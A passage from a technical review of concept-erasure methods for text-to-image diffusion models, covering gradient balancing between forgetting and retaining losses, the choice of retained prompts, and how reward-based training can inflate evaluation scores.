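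Comparing methods by where they edit is less informative. AdvUnlearn edits only the text encoder and does far more damage than UCE, although Ahn and Jung suggest that researchers have turned to the encoder because concepts are stored more locally there than in the U-Net, where they are spread across many layers. FMN changes only cross-attention and still loses 22% on two objects, although Komaei Koma and colleagues suggest that localised or structured edits preserve more.

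Two newer methods leave the model's weights unchanged and preserve the rest of the scene during sampling. Dai makes small corrections to the prompt's embeddings in the early denoising steps, when the layout and the pairing of colours with objects are still forming. The corrections align the attention of each remaining adjective with that of its noun, and push the remaining words away from what is left of the erased concept. *Mosaic* (2026), which works on flow-based models, uses the fact that the sampling directions with and without a concept differ mostly where the concept would appear in the image. This lets it erase several concepts from one scene and leave the rest largely unchanged.

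### Choosing the prompts to retain

Retraining the U-Net usually involves two losses, one for forgetting the target and one for retaining everything else. *Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ko, Li and colleagues, 2024) identifies two common mistakes in how researchers combine them.

The first is adding the two gradients together. If they point in conflicting directions, the larger one wins and the other loss gets worse. Ko and colleagues remove the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. With $g_f$ and $g_r$ as the gradients of the forgetting and retaining losses, the balanced gradient is

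$$\left(g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r\right) + \left(g_r - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}\,g_f\right) \quad \text{when } g_f \cdot g_r < 0$$

Suppose the retaining loss has gradient $g_r = (1, 0)$ and the forgetting loss has gradient $g_f = (-3, 1)$. Their plain sum is $(-2, 1)$, and a step against it would increase the retaining loss. The balanced gradient removes from each gradient the part that conflicts with the other, then adds the results to get $(0, 1) + (0.1, 0.3) = (0.1, 1.3)$. A small step against it reduces both losses. Multi-task learning already had this calculation, under the name gradient surgery.

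The second mistake is using retained images that are too alike. SalUn's retained images come from a single prompt, and Ko and colleagues found that the resulting model generated similar men and wall backgrounds for unrelated prompts. This may explain the brick walls that Komaei Koma and colleagues saw. It would also explain why SalUn's ImageReward score fell as the number of training images grew, since more images of the same thing would reinforce the repetition.

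To get more variety, Ko and colleagues have a language model write many prompts about the target and then remove the target from each. The image model's own outputs for these cleaned prompts become the retained set. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they used 800 images to forget and 800 to retain. The table gives the CLIP similarity between prompt and image for cleaned prompts held out of training.

| Model | Nudity erased | Van Gogh's style erased |
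|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.352 | 0.348 |
| SalUn | 0.312 | 0.280 |
| ESD | 0.329 | 0.298 |
| Balanced gradients, uniform images | 0.320 | – |
| Plain sum of gradients, varied images | 0.348 | 0.333 |
| Balanced gradients, varied images | 0.350 | 0.352 |

For nudity, the varied images account for nearly all of the improvement, and balancing the gradients adds 0.002. For Van Gogh, balancing adds 0.019. On these numbers, varying the images is the better choice for someone who has time for only one step, although Ko and colleagues present the two as equally necessary.

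One experiment erased a class from a small model trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. When the retained images came only from the two classes most similar to the erased one, the model generated the remaining classes correctly 24% of the time. When the same number of images was spread over all the remaining classes, it did so 68% of the time. Retaining only prompts for similar concepts is therefore risky, although a ten-class model can't show which mixture of prompts is right for Stable Diffusion.

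Ko and colleagues measured retention on Stable Diffusion only with CLIP similarity, so we don't know whether their method preserves counting or binding. Their cleaned prompts also stay close to the erased concept. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) argues for also testing retention on concepts that played no part in the unlearning. GenEval's prompts would work for this, as long as nobody adds them to the retained set.

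Training on pairs of nearly identical images might help a model preserve layout. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, add noise to an unsafe image and denoise it with a safe prompt, which removes the target but keeps the layout. They then train the model to prefer the safe image to the unsafe one. They also needed a separate retention loss, because this training doesn't by itself protect unrelated prompts.

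### Training on compositional scores

If retention losses protect composition only indirectly, a more direct approach is to reward the model for passing a compositional test. *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation* (2026) does this with models that haven't had anything erased. On prompts with seven concepts, its model's images get 79% of the concepts right. Since erased models mostly fail by leaving things out, similar training might repair them. It could also bring the erased concept back, as fine-tuning after erasure sometimes does, so the erasure tests would need repeating afterwards.

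The erasure methods covered here that train on rewards use coarser rewards. *FlowErase-RL* rewards CLIP similarity, and ShieldDiff, as Ahn and Jung describe it, combines scores from CLIP and the nudity detector NudeNet. NudeNet can miss badly garbled bodies, so a model could get part of that reward by drawing people worse. EraseFlow uses a constant reward because Kusumba and colleagues consider reward models potentially vulnerable.

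Training a model on a score makes that score a poor test, because it can rise without the images getting better. In the earlier example with a good VQA model, the erased model's images satisfied 70% of their questions and scored 0.71, against 0.79 for the base model. If training taught the erased model to make wrong images that the VQA model marks as correct 42% of the time instead of 15%, it would also score 0.79, though its images would still be right only 70% of the time. A model trained against GenEval's detector could similarly raise its score by learning to draw objects the way COCO photographs show them.

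*Pref-GRPO* (2025) shows this happening with reward models. Training FLUX.1-dev to maximise HPS v2 produced oversaturated images, and maximising another reward model, UnifiedReward, produced dark ones. The paper's method trains on which of two images is better instead of on a separate score for each. Its 600 test prompts don't overlap with the 5,000 training prompts, and it measures image quality with ImageReward, PickScore and an aesthetic score, none of which served as a training reward.

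Choosing settings by their test scores causes a milder version of the problem. Yousaf and colleagues chose 15 neighbours for SAGE after comparing seven values on prompts from their own safety tests. With 5, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 and 100 neighbours, the average attack success rates were 3.8%, 1.1%, 3.3%, 3.2%, 1.4%, 4.1% and 2.3%. These rates don't follow a trend, so 15 may have scored best partly by luck, and SAGE's published attack rates are probably a little too low. The TIFA scores are less affected because Yousaf and colleagues didn't use TIFA to choose the number of neighbours. But they designed SAGE's two loss functions after studying how DES failed on TIFA, so SAGE's small drops in score on GenEval and T2I-CompBench++ are a more independent check.

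Researchers could train an erased model on composition using the 700 training prompts in each T2I-CompBench++ category, with BLIP-VQA as the judge. They could then test it on GenEval, since both the prompts and the detector would be new to the model. Having people check a sample of the images would still help, because BLIP-VQA and the detector may share some mistakes.
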